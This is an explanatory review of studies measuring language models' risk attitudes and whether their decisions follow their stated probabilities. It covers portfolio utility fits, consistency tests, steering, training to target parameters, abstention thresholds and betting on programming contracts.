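Buchanan and Foster tested seven open and five closed models, none of which reasoned before answering. The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. They estimated the closed models' parameters from repeated choices, sending 20 requests for each version of a menu. The last column below shows the fitted formula's results for the first example, excluding any effect of the options' order.

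| Model | κ | β | Predicted chance of choosing B (12%, deviation 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.003 | 86% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.003 | 97% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.004 | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | over 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.393 | 0.004 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.284 | 0.005 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.005 | 69% |
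| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 82% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.008 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.009 | 53% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.011 | 55% |

Every β is positive and statistically significant, so all twelve models count as risk-averse. Yet all of them should favour the riskier portfolio in this menu because its extra return is large. In the closer choice, the two Qwen models should still take the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o should take the safer one. The predictions near 50% for Llama 8B and Ministral mostly reflect a low κ, meaning the portfolios' features barely affect their answers.

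The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' score gaps on menus that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make the estimates of β as precise as possible. It explained only 48% to 71% on randomly selected menus, although the estimates changed little.

### Six tests of consistency

A utility function makes sense only if choices are reasonably consistent, so Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests:

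| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with the listed options | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Dominance | Prefers a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Reaches a point of indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
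| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Irrelevant third option | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they gave nearly all the probability to one of two identical options. Most of the open models favoured the first option. To remove this effect elsewhere, the researchers presented each menu in both orders and averaged the results.

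The scoring exaggerates the contrast between passes and failures. The tests of dominance, transitivity and continuity check only which option a model favours, after the correction for order. The two failed tests measure how strongly it favours an option, so a model can do badly on them without changing its preferred portfolio.

Position does change some choices, however. When menus were shown in both orders, the open models picked the same position both times in 0% of menus where one portfolio was better in every respect, 14% of menus with a trade-off between return and risk, and 42% of menus where the fitted utilities were equal. Position therefore matters most in close choices, which are also the ones that depend on risk attitude.

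### Risk-averse portfolios and neutral gambles

These results seem to conflict with Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that recent models are close to risk-neutral when they choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Part of the conflict comes from the definition of risk aversion. Suppose one token in that test counts as one percentage point of return. An even chance of 20 or nothing then has a utility of 10 − 200β, and a sure 9 has a utility of 9 − 81β. An agent prefers the gamble if its β is below 1/119, or about 0.0084, and ten of the twelve models have a β below that. These ten would choose the gamble over a sure 9 but take a sure 10 over the gamble, so they would score 9.5, which a risk-neutral model can also score.

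The same β implies much more caution when outcomes are more spread out. At a β of 0.0045, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is worth the same as a guaranteed return of 5.6%. The conversion from tokens to percentage points is arbitrary, and no portfolio in the study was free of risk. Still, the calculation shows that a β reliably above zero is compatible with nearly risk-neutral choices in small gambles.

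Lack of room to reason is another possible cause. Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller open models explain their reasoning before choosing. Estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 (8B). All four stayed risk-averse, and the effect of position grew. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't make such models risk-neutral, though it may do so for stronger ones.

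The word "portfolio" may also contribute to the caution, because writing about investment usually advises people to balance return against risk, and a model could be repeating that advice. The study didn't test this by putting the same numbers in a story without investments. Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the caution, because the prompt states each expected return and a risk-neutral model only has to pick the larger one.

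It did test other layouts, which had large effects on two models. When a compact list replaced the full sentences, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 8B, close to risk neutrality, and from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral. The nearly fourfold range in the main results therefore depends partly on the wording. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions.

Finally, the two studies tested different models. Most models in the portfolio study are small or from older generations, and Mikaelson and colleagues also found clear risk aversion in GPT-4.1. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the task.

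### Theories of human choice

The quadratic function is a form of expected utility, but a test with explicit probabilities gave different results for one of the same models, Gemma 2 (9B). In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked the model to choose between two gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random one and asked again, 3,000 times in all. The gambles the model chose most often show what it prefers.

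Three probabilities that add up to 100% can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so the results form a map. If $0 has a utility of zero, the expected utility of a gamble is

p(50) × u(50) + p(100) × u(100).

Gambles with equal expected utility therefore lie on straight, parallel lines. Prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, predicts curves that fan out across the triangle. Zhu and colleagues found that neither pattern resembled Gemma's map. They compared the maps by eye and used only one set of parameters for prospect theory, so others might fit better. The portfolio study couldn't have revealed such a mismatch because its prompts, which gave only a mean and a standard deviation, couldn't test how the model treats particular probabilities.

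Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted prospect theory's parameters to seven models. They took 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people and gave each pair to each model 256 times. In their version of the theory, a gain x has the value x^σ and a loss of the same size has the value −λx^σ. σ describes how quickly the value of extra money diminishes, λ is the extra weight on losses, and γ controls how the model distorts probabilities.

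For people, the earlier study found a σ of 0.67 and a λ of 2.63. The fits for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were too poor to interpret. Among the other five models, σ ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, but λ ranged from 0.01, at which a model almost ignores losses, to 4.0 for GPT-5-Mini. A lower σ means stronger aversion to risky gains under the formula Wang and colleagues use, although they describe the models' risk aversion as slightly weaker than people's. Without probability distortion, a 50% chance of winning 100 is worth about 36 at a σ of 0.67 and 25 at a σ of 0.5.

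The two newer models in the study, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, could reason but were told in the prompt not to calculate expected values. In other tests, that calculation seems to make recent models risk-neutral, so these estimates describe how the models choose when told not to do it.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the percentages with words such as "likely" or "doubtful". To match each word to a percentage, they found the point at which a model was equally willing to choose a prize whether its odds were given as the word or the number. Even with matched meanings, λ and γ often changed substantially, while σ was fairly stable for most models. The smaller models varied most. A λ fitted using percentages is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat losses when someone describes the odds in words.

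The stage of training may also affect whether a utility function fits a model's choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that standard utility functions fit instruction-tuned models better than they fit base models or models trained further on human feedback.

### Imitating people in four cities

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of people surveyed in Sydney (64 people), Hong Kong (997), Dhaka (101) and Nanjing (145). The models faced the same lotteries and role-played each respondent, given the person's age, gender, education, income and city. The researchers then estimated r in the utility function x^(1 − r)/(1 − r), where zero is risk-neutral and higher values are more risk-averse.

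| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One Sydney lottery gave respondents an even chance of 20 or 0.5, worth 10.25 on average. The estimates imply certainty equivalents of about 7.3 for the people, 5.6 for o1-mini and 1.7 for GPT-4o. The models were more cautious than the people in seven of the eight comparisons, all except o1-mini in Hong Kong. Song and colleagues overlook this exception when they write that the pattern appears in all four cities.

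Prompts in Chinese made the imitation worse. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's estimated risk-aversion parameter rose from 0.357 to 0.951, further above the human estimate of 0.130. For Hong Kong, o1-mini's fell from 0.509 to 0.390, further below the human estimate of 0.765.

A high r here may only mean that the models overestimate people's caution. The models' estimates also had a similar distribution in every city, while people's varied more from city to city.

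### Training a model to a chosen parameter

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two values of β, 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) and 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap that an agent with the target β would have, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between that gap and the model's own. On menus the model hadn't seen, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. The differences are still too small to matter in practice.

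Bringing β to its target didn't by itself make the model's choices consistent. An earlier training method also reached the nearly neutral target, but the model scored only 0.61 on reflexivity and 0.36 on the test with an irrelevant third option. Adding direct penalties for these inconsistencies raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.95.

All of these tests used the portfolio format of the training menus. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, some cautious models were no longer cautious in a new format, which suggests that success on similar menus is weak evidence about other decisions. They also found that in all four of their models, statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules for particular situations.

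Character training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, though their general knowledge barely changed. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, answering without calculating and turning down favourable gambles close to the intended threshold.

### Steering and alignment training

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Zhu and colleagues recorded Gemma's internal activations while it judged gambles and used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted its preferences. Adding this pattern to the activations made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made it more cautious. A pattern based on the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on its choices.

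The steering also changed the model's ratings of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. It worked best in a late layer for choices and in an early layer for ratings, which suggests that no single internal variable controls the model's attitude to risk. The researchers chose the best layers using the same gambles and activities they report results on, so the effects may be smaller on others.

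Training a model for another purpose can also change its risk attitude. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, an earlier version of their study of 50 models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained a Mistral model on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A typical example was a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral, but after training it called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers.

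It also invested less in a hypothetical asset that had an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. This task is useful for ranking models but not for estimating a risk-aversion parameter, because the asset's average gain is zero. Any risk-averse agent should therefore invest nothing, and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer one amount over another.

Ouyang and colleagues then asked the models to predict companies' future investment from transcripts of their earnings calls. The average score fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 after, so the trained model predicted almost no change. A forecast of a company's investment shouldn't depend on the forecaster's attitude to risk, so the training seems to have changed something broader, perhaps how readily the model commits to an answer.

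### Whether the original attitude was a trait

Even if retraining changes a model's risk attitude, that attitude could have been stable before, with the model choosing consistently in every format. A better test of stability is how much the estimate varies while the weights stay the same. By that standard, Gemma 4's attitude to portfolios looks fairly stable, while Llama 8B's estimate changed about sixtyfold with the layout.

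Training models to a target value shows that the estimation method works, because the method recovered the values the researchers had chosen. The quadratic function explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores of both trained Llama models, compared with 89% for the original model, so the original followed such a function only approximately.

The same Llama model could learn either target, so its architecture doesn't fix its risk attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compared several ways of changing risk preferences and found that post-training had more stable effects than instructions or examples in the prompt. An estimate of β therefore describes one version of a model. Given Ouyang and colleagues' result, it may be worth measuring β again after any further training, even if none of the new examples mention risk.

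## Testing whether actions follow stated probabilities

When a problem doesn't give the odds, researchers can record the probability a model states and the decision it makes in each case, then estimate how the decisions depend on the probabilities. This shows how much risk the model accepts and whether its decisions are related to its stated probabilities.

### From answers to an implied threshold

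Suppose a model reads several hundred patient descriptions. In one set of runs it states the probability p that each patient has kidney disease, and in another it decides whether to order a test. The researcher can then fit the curve

log-odds of testing = a + b × log-odds of p.

The model's implied threshold is the value of p at which it is equally likely to test or not. At that point the right-hand side is zero, so the log-odds of p are −a/b. If a is 2.2 and b is 2, the log-odds are −1.1, which gives a threshold of 25%.

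The slope b measures how sharply the decision changes around the threshold. With these values, the model tests 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% chance of disease and 80% of those to whom it gives 40%. If a were 0.55 and b were 0.5, the threshold would still be 25%, but the model would test 37% of the first group and 59% of the second. Its stated probabilities would then have much less influence on its decisions.

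A prompt can set a 20% threshold directly by instructing the model to test if the probability of illness is at least 20%. By the break-even rule, the same threshold follows if the prompt describes a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offers a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. If the prompt doesn't specify how bad each error is, the fitted threshold shows how the model seems to weigh them. A fitted threshold of 25%, for example, means that the model treats a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm.

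### Danger ratings in three tasks

Sun and colleagues used this design to test whether a model's risk attitude carries over from one kind of decision to another. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through an invisible wind, watching a patient's vital signs to assign one of five urgency levels, and dividing money among investments of low, medium and high volatility. Each model completed every task 100 times and rated the danger from 0 to 100 each time.

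The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and fitted a curve for the expected category at each danger rating. Risk sensitivity is the slope of the statistical model behind the curve, and risk attitude is the area under the curve, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A language model that chose category 5 at ratings below 40 and category 1 above would have a risk attitude of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6. One that switched at 60 would score 3.4 and count as more aggressive.

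All six models became more cautious as their danger ratings rose. Sensitivity varied from task to task, but five of the models, all except Grok 4, ranked in the same order in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues concluded from the consistent ranking that risk attitude is a stable property of most of the models. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The table shows the rank correlation for each pair of tasks and a measure of overall agreement from 0 to 1.

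| Comparison | All six models | Without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and investment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drone and triage | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Drone and investment | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All three tasks (Kendall's W) | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With all six models included, the correlations of 0.33 have a p-value of 0.469, so they are not evidence of agreement. The overall figure of 0.62, which follows from the reported ranks, has a p-value of about 0.10.

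The agreement among the other five models is still unlikely to be luck. Three random rankings of five models would all match about once in 14,400 times. Even if the researchers could choose which of the six models to drop, they would find a perfect match by chance less than once in 2,000 times. However, Grok 4 moved from one end of the ranking to the other, so testing it only on triage would have wrongly suggested that it would be cautious when piloting a drone. Grok 4 was also less consistent within tasks. For similar danger ratings in triage, it chose its most common category only 66% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the same one.

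A stable ranking doesn't necessarily show a stable attitude to risk, because the ratings are not probabilities of a defined event. Suppose two models make identical decisions, but one rates every situation 20 points more dangerous. That model's curve shifts to the right, so it scores as more aggressive in all three tasks. The index can't distinguish a model that accepts more danger from one that gives the same danger a higher rating.

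The drone ratings are also a problem because the model gave them after each flight, when it had information on how many walls it had hit and how much battery remained. A model that flew recklessly may rate the course as dangerous because of its own collisions, so the decision could have influenced the rating.

Sun and colleagues also report that the models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did, and suggest that alignment training pushes models towards an average. Some of this difference comes from sample size, because six people drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution would, on average, span only about half the range that 100 people would.

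### Does the decision reveal more than the number?

If a stated probability is the belief a model acts on, it should reflect all the model's information about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues based a test on this idea that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about them, the disease should be equally common among the patients it diagnosed and those it didn't. Suppose instead that 18 of the 40 diagnosed patients have the disease (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%). The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the diagnoses contain information about the patients that it leaves out, so it lacks the property Yamin and colleagues call sufficiency.

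The other test is monotonicity. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. With only two actions, this means the model should never become less likely to give a positive diagnosis as the probability rises.

Both tests follow from a loose definition of rationality. The agent tends to choose actions with higher expected utility, but it may choose partly at random or stay close to a default policy. Its utilities can be almost anything, provided they depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, the theory could explain any behaviour, for example by giving the agent a preference for diagnosing patients over 60. Yamin and colleagues proved that data passing both tests could have come from an agent that meets this definition and holds the stated beliefs.

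They tested four models on four diagnostic problems, with 200 cases each. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the sufficiency test. To measure how large the failures were, they compared predictions of the true diagnosis made with and without the model's decision. Including the decision reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Monotonicity, by contrast, clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in only one, Llama on children with fever.

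The sufficiency failures don't prove that the models were hiding anything. The probability and the decision came from separate runs, which stops one answer from influencing the other but also creates some of the mismatch. The model may use different evidence in each run, so a decision from one can add information to a probability from another, just as an average of two forecasts is often better than either. A model could therefore act exactly on its belief in every run and still fail the test.

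Passing would not prove honesty either. An agent that states random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, and a skilled enough deceiver could pass both tests.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, handled this noise by treating a model's belief as a hidden quantity that no single answer reveals exactly. For every case, they asked the model 16 questions in separate requests. In three, they asked for a likelihood, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13, they asked for a decision, using prompts that included four versions each of the threshold, error-cost and betting prompts described above.

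The test assumes that each case has one hidden belief z between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities scatter around z, and the chance of taking an action rises with z along a curve like the one for kidney tests. If so, an observer who sees only the stated probabilities should be able to infer z and predict the actions. The predictions will fail if a model's answers have no common source.

The experiment covered nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden quantities instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

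One stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it provided over 90% of the full set's predictive power above guessing. For example, if the full set of answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order at least 86% correctly. This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability reflects something that also guides its decisions.

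A model can get the ordering right without following its instructions. A model told to test patients above 10% might test only those above 40%. An observer could predict its decisions perfectly, but patients between 10% and 40% would go untested. Smolin and Wilder compared fitted thresholds with instructed ones for three of the models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones and barely changed whether the prompt gave a probability, error costs or a bet. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reasonable.

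A model's belief also depends on its reasoning in a particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then drew repeated probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning, and the other half remained even when the reasoning was the same. A probability stated in one run is therefore only a rough guide to the belief in another, even for the same model and patient.

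### When the prompt states the cost of an error

Declining to answer a question is also a decision under uncertainty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10. But on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

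Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, counting an answer only when the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. This improved every model's score, and they concluded that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it.

The scores on this exam support only part of that conclusion. They show that the models should have answered less often, but not that their confidence identified which questions to answer. At penalties of 10 or more, the outside rule raised GPT-5-nano's adjusted score from −0.69 to −0.004 and GPT-4.1-mini's from −0.85 to −0.17. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-5-nano stated 51% confidence on average and rarely reached the 91% needed to answer, so the rule made it abstain on nearly every question.

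One possible explanation is that the models couldn't turn a penalty into a threshold. Moon (2026) removed that step in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* by stating the threshold. In one test, the prompt showed 12 versions of small open models an answer they had given earlier and asked whether to submit it or abstain. It also stated the probability that the answer was correct, so the models didn't have to estimate it themselves. If that probability is 70%, a model should submit the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

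The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it. Even a model whose responses changed gradually around the right thresholds could have scored 0.22. These models therefore seem not to apply the rule even when the prompt gives them the probability. The prompt also showed the question and the answer, so they may have relied on their own judgment of the answer instead.

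A researcher who saw only the abstention rate at one threshold would have missed this failure and might have concluded that the models were being careful. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate at a threshold of 75% rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

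Larger models do respond to stated thresholds, but not accurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let it abstain. They had already measured its confidence from its token probabilities, corrected for calibration. When the prompt urged caution without stating a threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

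They then told it to abstain below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. In the fitted model, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

stated threshold ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. An obedient model with 80% confidence would switch at a threshold of 80%, but GPT-4o switched at about 46%. Even at full confidence it would switch at 82%, so it abstained too readily at every level. It did combine its confidence with the instruction, but with the wrong weights.

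The prompt's wording mattered here too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold when the wording is favourable, but they are weaker evidence of how it usually behaves.

### Training models to apply stated costs

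*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* measured how often models choose an action that contradicts the probability they state in the same reply, and how often they change that probability when only the payoffs have changed. The study tested six small open models on 200 cases, such as predicting whether a student would drop out. It presented each case with five pairs of error costs and in eight equivalent forms, including insurance, bets and trades.

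When the models gave only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of the actions contradicted the stated probability. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. When *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* had the models write out their reasoning, three of the six contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of cases. Those three could evidently apply the costs, but did so reliably only when they wrote out the calculation.

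Stated probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned payoffs. For replies without reasoning, they shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. The evidence about each student was the same, so the stated chance of dropping out should not have changed. A model that gives one probability in a neutral setting may therefore give a different one when something is at stake.

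The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions that those probabilities and the costs implied. The training data didn't include the actual outcomes, so the training could make the models' actions more consistent with their forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate. Contradictions became less common, and the improvement carried over almost fully to new subjects.

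The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the payoffs. For a class of descriptions absent from training, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases. The six models trained to write out the calculation did better overall, and three of them erred in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. But with unfamiliar descriptions, three of the six did worse than before training. They had apparently learned some of the calculation as a routine for particular kinds of prompt.

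Stability of belief showed the opposite pattern. Training without written reasoning reduced the shift in belief to between 2 and 12 points, and new descriptions of the payoffs added at most 2 points. The shift was two to three times as large in new subject areas as in familiar ones.

The researchers also left out one or both error costs from some prompts, so that no action was justified. Before training, models that answered without reasoning correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and almost 100%. When all the costs were present, the trained models made better decisions than before, but their actions still contradicted their stated probabilities in 12% to 27% of cases. Models trained only on complete cases, with written reasoning, contradicted theirs in 2% to 18%, so the researchers passed complete cases to these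 models. This combination gave the best results for five of the six models, handling 88% to 99% of cases correctly.

### Beliefs decoded from internal activity

A model may have information that it never states. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in the internal activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a small text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained probes on its activations to detect its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position.

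Regret, the value lost by not making the best move, can be calculated from a belief and a set of values. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that a prize worth 10 is on the left and a 40% chance that it is on the right, and goes right. Its expected payoff is 4. Going left would have had an expected payoff of 6, and knowing where the prize was would have guaranteed 10. The expected regret is therefore 6, of which 2 comes from acting against its own belief (the belief-action gap) and 4 comes from not knowing where the prize was (the value of the missing information).

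Okcu and colleagues calculated both parts for 3,194 moves, first when the model had to move immediately and then after it had reasoned:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell from 69% to 46% of the regret, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain.

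Both parts depend heavily on the quality of the estimates. The prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, so the "missing information" is uncertainty in what the probe could decode, rather than anything hidden from the model. The probe identified the exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after it. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among four directions would predict 25%. A move that seems to contradict the model's belief may instead reflect a value that the researchers failed to infer.

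Direct questions provided simpler evidence, though from only three cases. In each, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered in a separate request that the way was blocked. Changes in the model's preferred move during reasoning also seldom followed corrected beliefs. Among 682 such changes, the correctness of its answers about the current situation changed in only 14.

Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether Gemma 3 27B acts on its confidence, since decoding information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. They compared its activations on questions where it was confident and unconfident, then added the difference to its activations on new questions. Gemma abstained on 7% of the questions when they raised its confidence as far as they could and on 66.5% when they lowered it. They concluded that confidence causes the decision to answer or abstain.

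This is less surprising given how they defined confidence. They sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The activations they added may therefore directly push the model towards or away from abstaining, as well as carry any judgement about the answer.

Okcu and colleagues mostly failed to change particular moves by editing the model's activations. Adding a pattern associated with a chosen direction produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. But inserting a sentence that recommended the model's second choice into its reasoning worked in 62.5% of cases when the model was almost certain of its move, and in all cases when its certainty was below 70%.

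### Two explanations for a mismatch

When a model's decision contradicts its stated probability, the probability may not reflect what the model believes, or the model may believe it but fail to act on it. In the first case, a better question might reveal the belief. In the second, the user could still take the stated probability and apply the decision rule outside the model.

Small models' problem is clearly in part that they don't use the stated probability. Moon's models ignored a probability that the prompt supplied, and those trained to be coherent had contradicted numbers in their own replies. Neither result depends on knowing what the models really believed. Written reasoning improved performance, which also suggests that the models had difficulty applying the rule.

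For stronger models, stated probabilities seem to be good but incomplete measures of belief. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that these numbers are related to what guides decisions. But Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities each helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other. The two correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. If both reflect the belief behind the decision, neither captures it fully. Wang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model's decision to answer may fit its internal probability better than its stated confidence.

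A third possible cause of a mismatch with the instructions is that the model weights the outcomes differently from the prompt. A model that gives weight to helpfulness and none to points would answer every question whatever the penalty, even if its beliefs were accurate. Wang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their models almost never abstained, so the decisions varied little, which makes it hard to tell whether confidence played any role.

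A researcher could separate these explanations by presenting the same decision in three ways: with the probability supplied, with the model stating its own probability first, and with the probability and the decision requested in separate runs. Errors when the probability is supplied would suggest a problem with the rule or the weights, and a consistent but misplaced threshold would suggest the weights. If errors appeared only in separate runs, the likely cause would be a belief that changes between runs or when the prompt mentions payoffs. The supplied probability should be for an event such as a draw from an urn, where the model has no belief of its own to substitute.

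## Accepting contracts and placing bets

If a model gains or loses something depending on an uncertain event, a single experiment can record its forecast, its decision and the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used the model's own success as the event, offering models small programming jobs that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for code that failed. By the break-even rule, a risk-neutral model should accept any job that it has more than a 50% chance of completing.

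### Nine programming contracts

Each model received nine jobs in a row. For each job, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was then told whether the code had passed. Earlier jobs and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could use them in later replies.

Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every tested model had failed. They used each possible order of solvable and unsolvable jobs once, which gives 2⁹, or 512, sequences. Half the jobs were therefore solvable, and a model would break even on average if it accepted every job or declined every job. A model that perfectly distinguished solvable from unsolvable jobs would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered. The newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received slightly adjusted sets.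 All models worked without reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before stating its chances of success.

Every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth job. The feedback may be part of the reason, because it covered only the jobs a model accepted. A model that chose even slightly well would succeed at more than half of those jobs, a higher rate than it would have across the full set.

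### Accepting less without judging better

A model's average profit per job offered is half the difference between the share of solvable jobs it accepts and the share of unsolvable jobs it accepts. If it accepts 95% of the solvable jobs and 81% of the unsolvable ones, it earns (0.95 − 0.81)/2, or 7 cents per job. With a stricter threshold, it might accept 65% and 35% and earn 15 cents. The model could be equally good at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones in both cases, with an AUC of about 71%.

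Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. By the fifth job it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUC did not improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer jobs.

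### Consistent choices based on inflated probabilities

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions followed from the stated probabilities. For each level of accumulated profit w, they found the threshold that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. At its threshold p, a model is indifferent between keeping w and accepting the job, so

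p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

This equation gives the utility function u one dollar at a time. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 70% at zero profit gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.33, so losing a dollar counts about 2.33 times as much as gaining one. Every model's fitted utility rose with profit, as expected utility requires, and every model appeared risk-averse.

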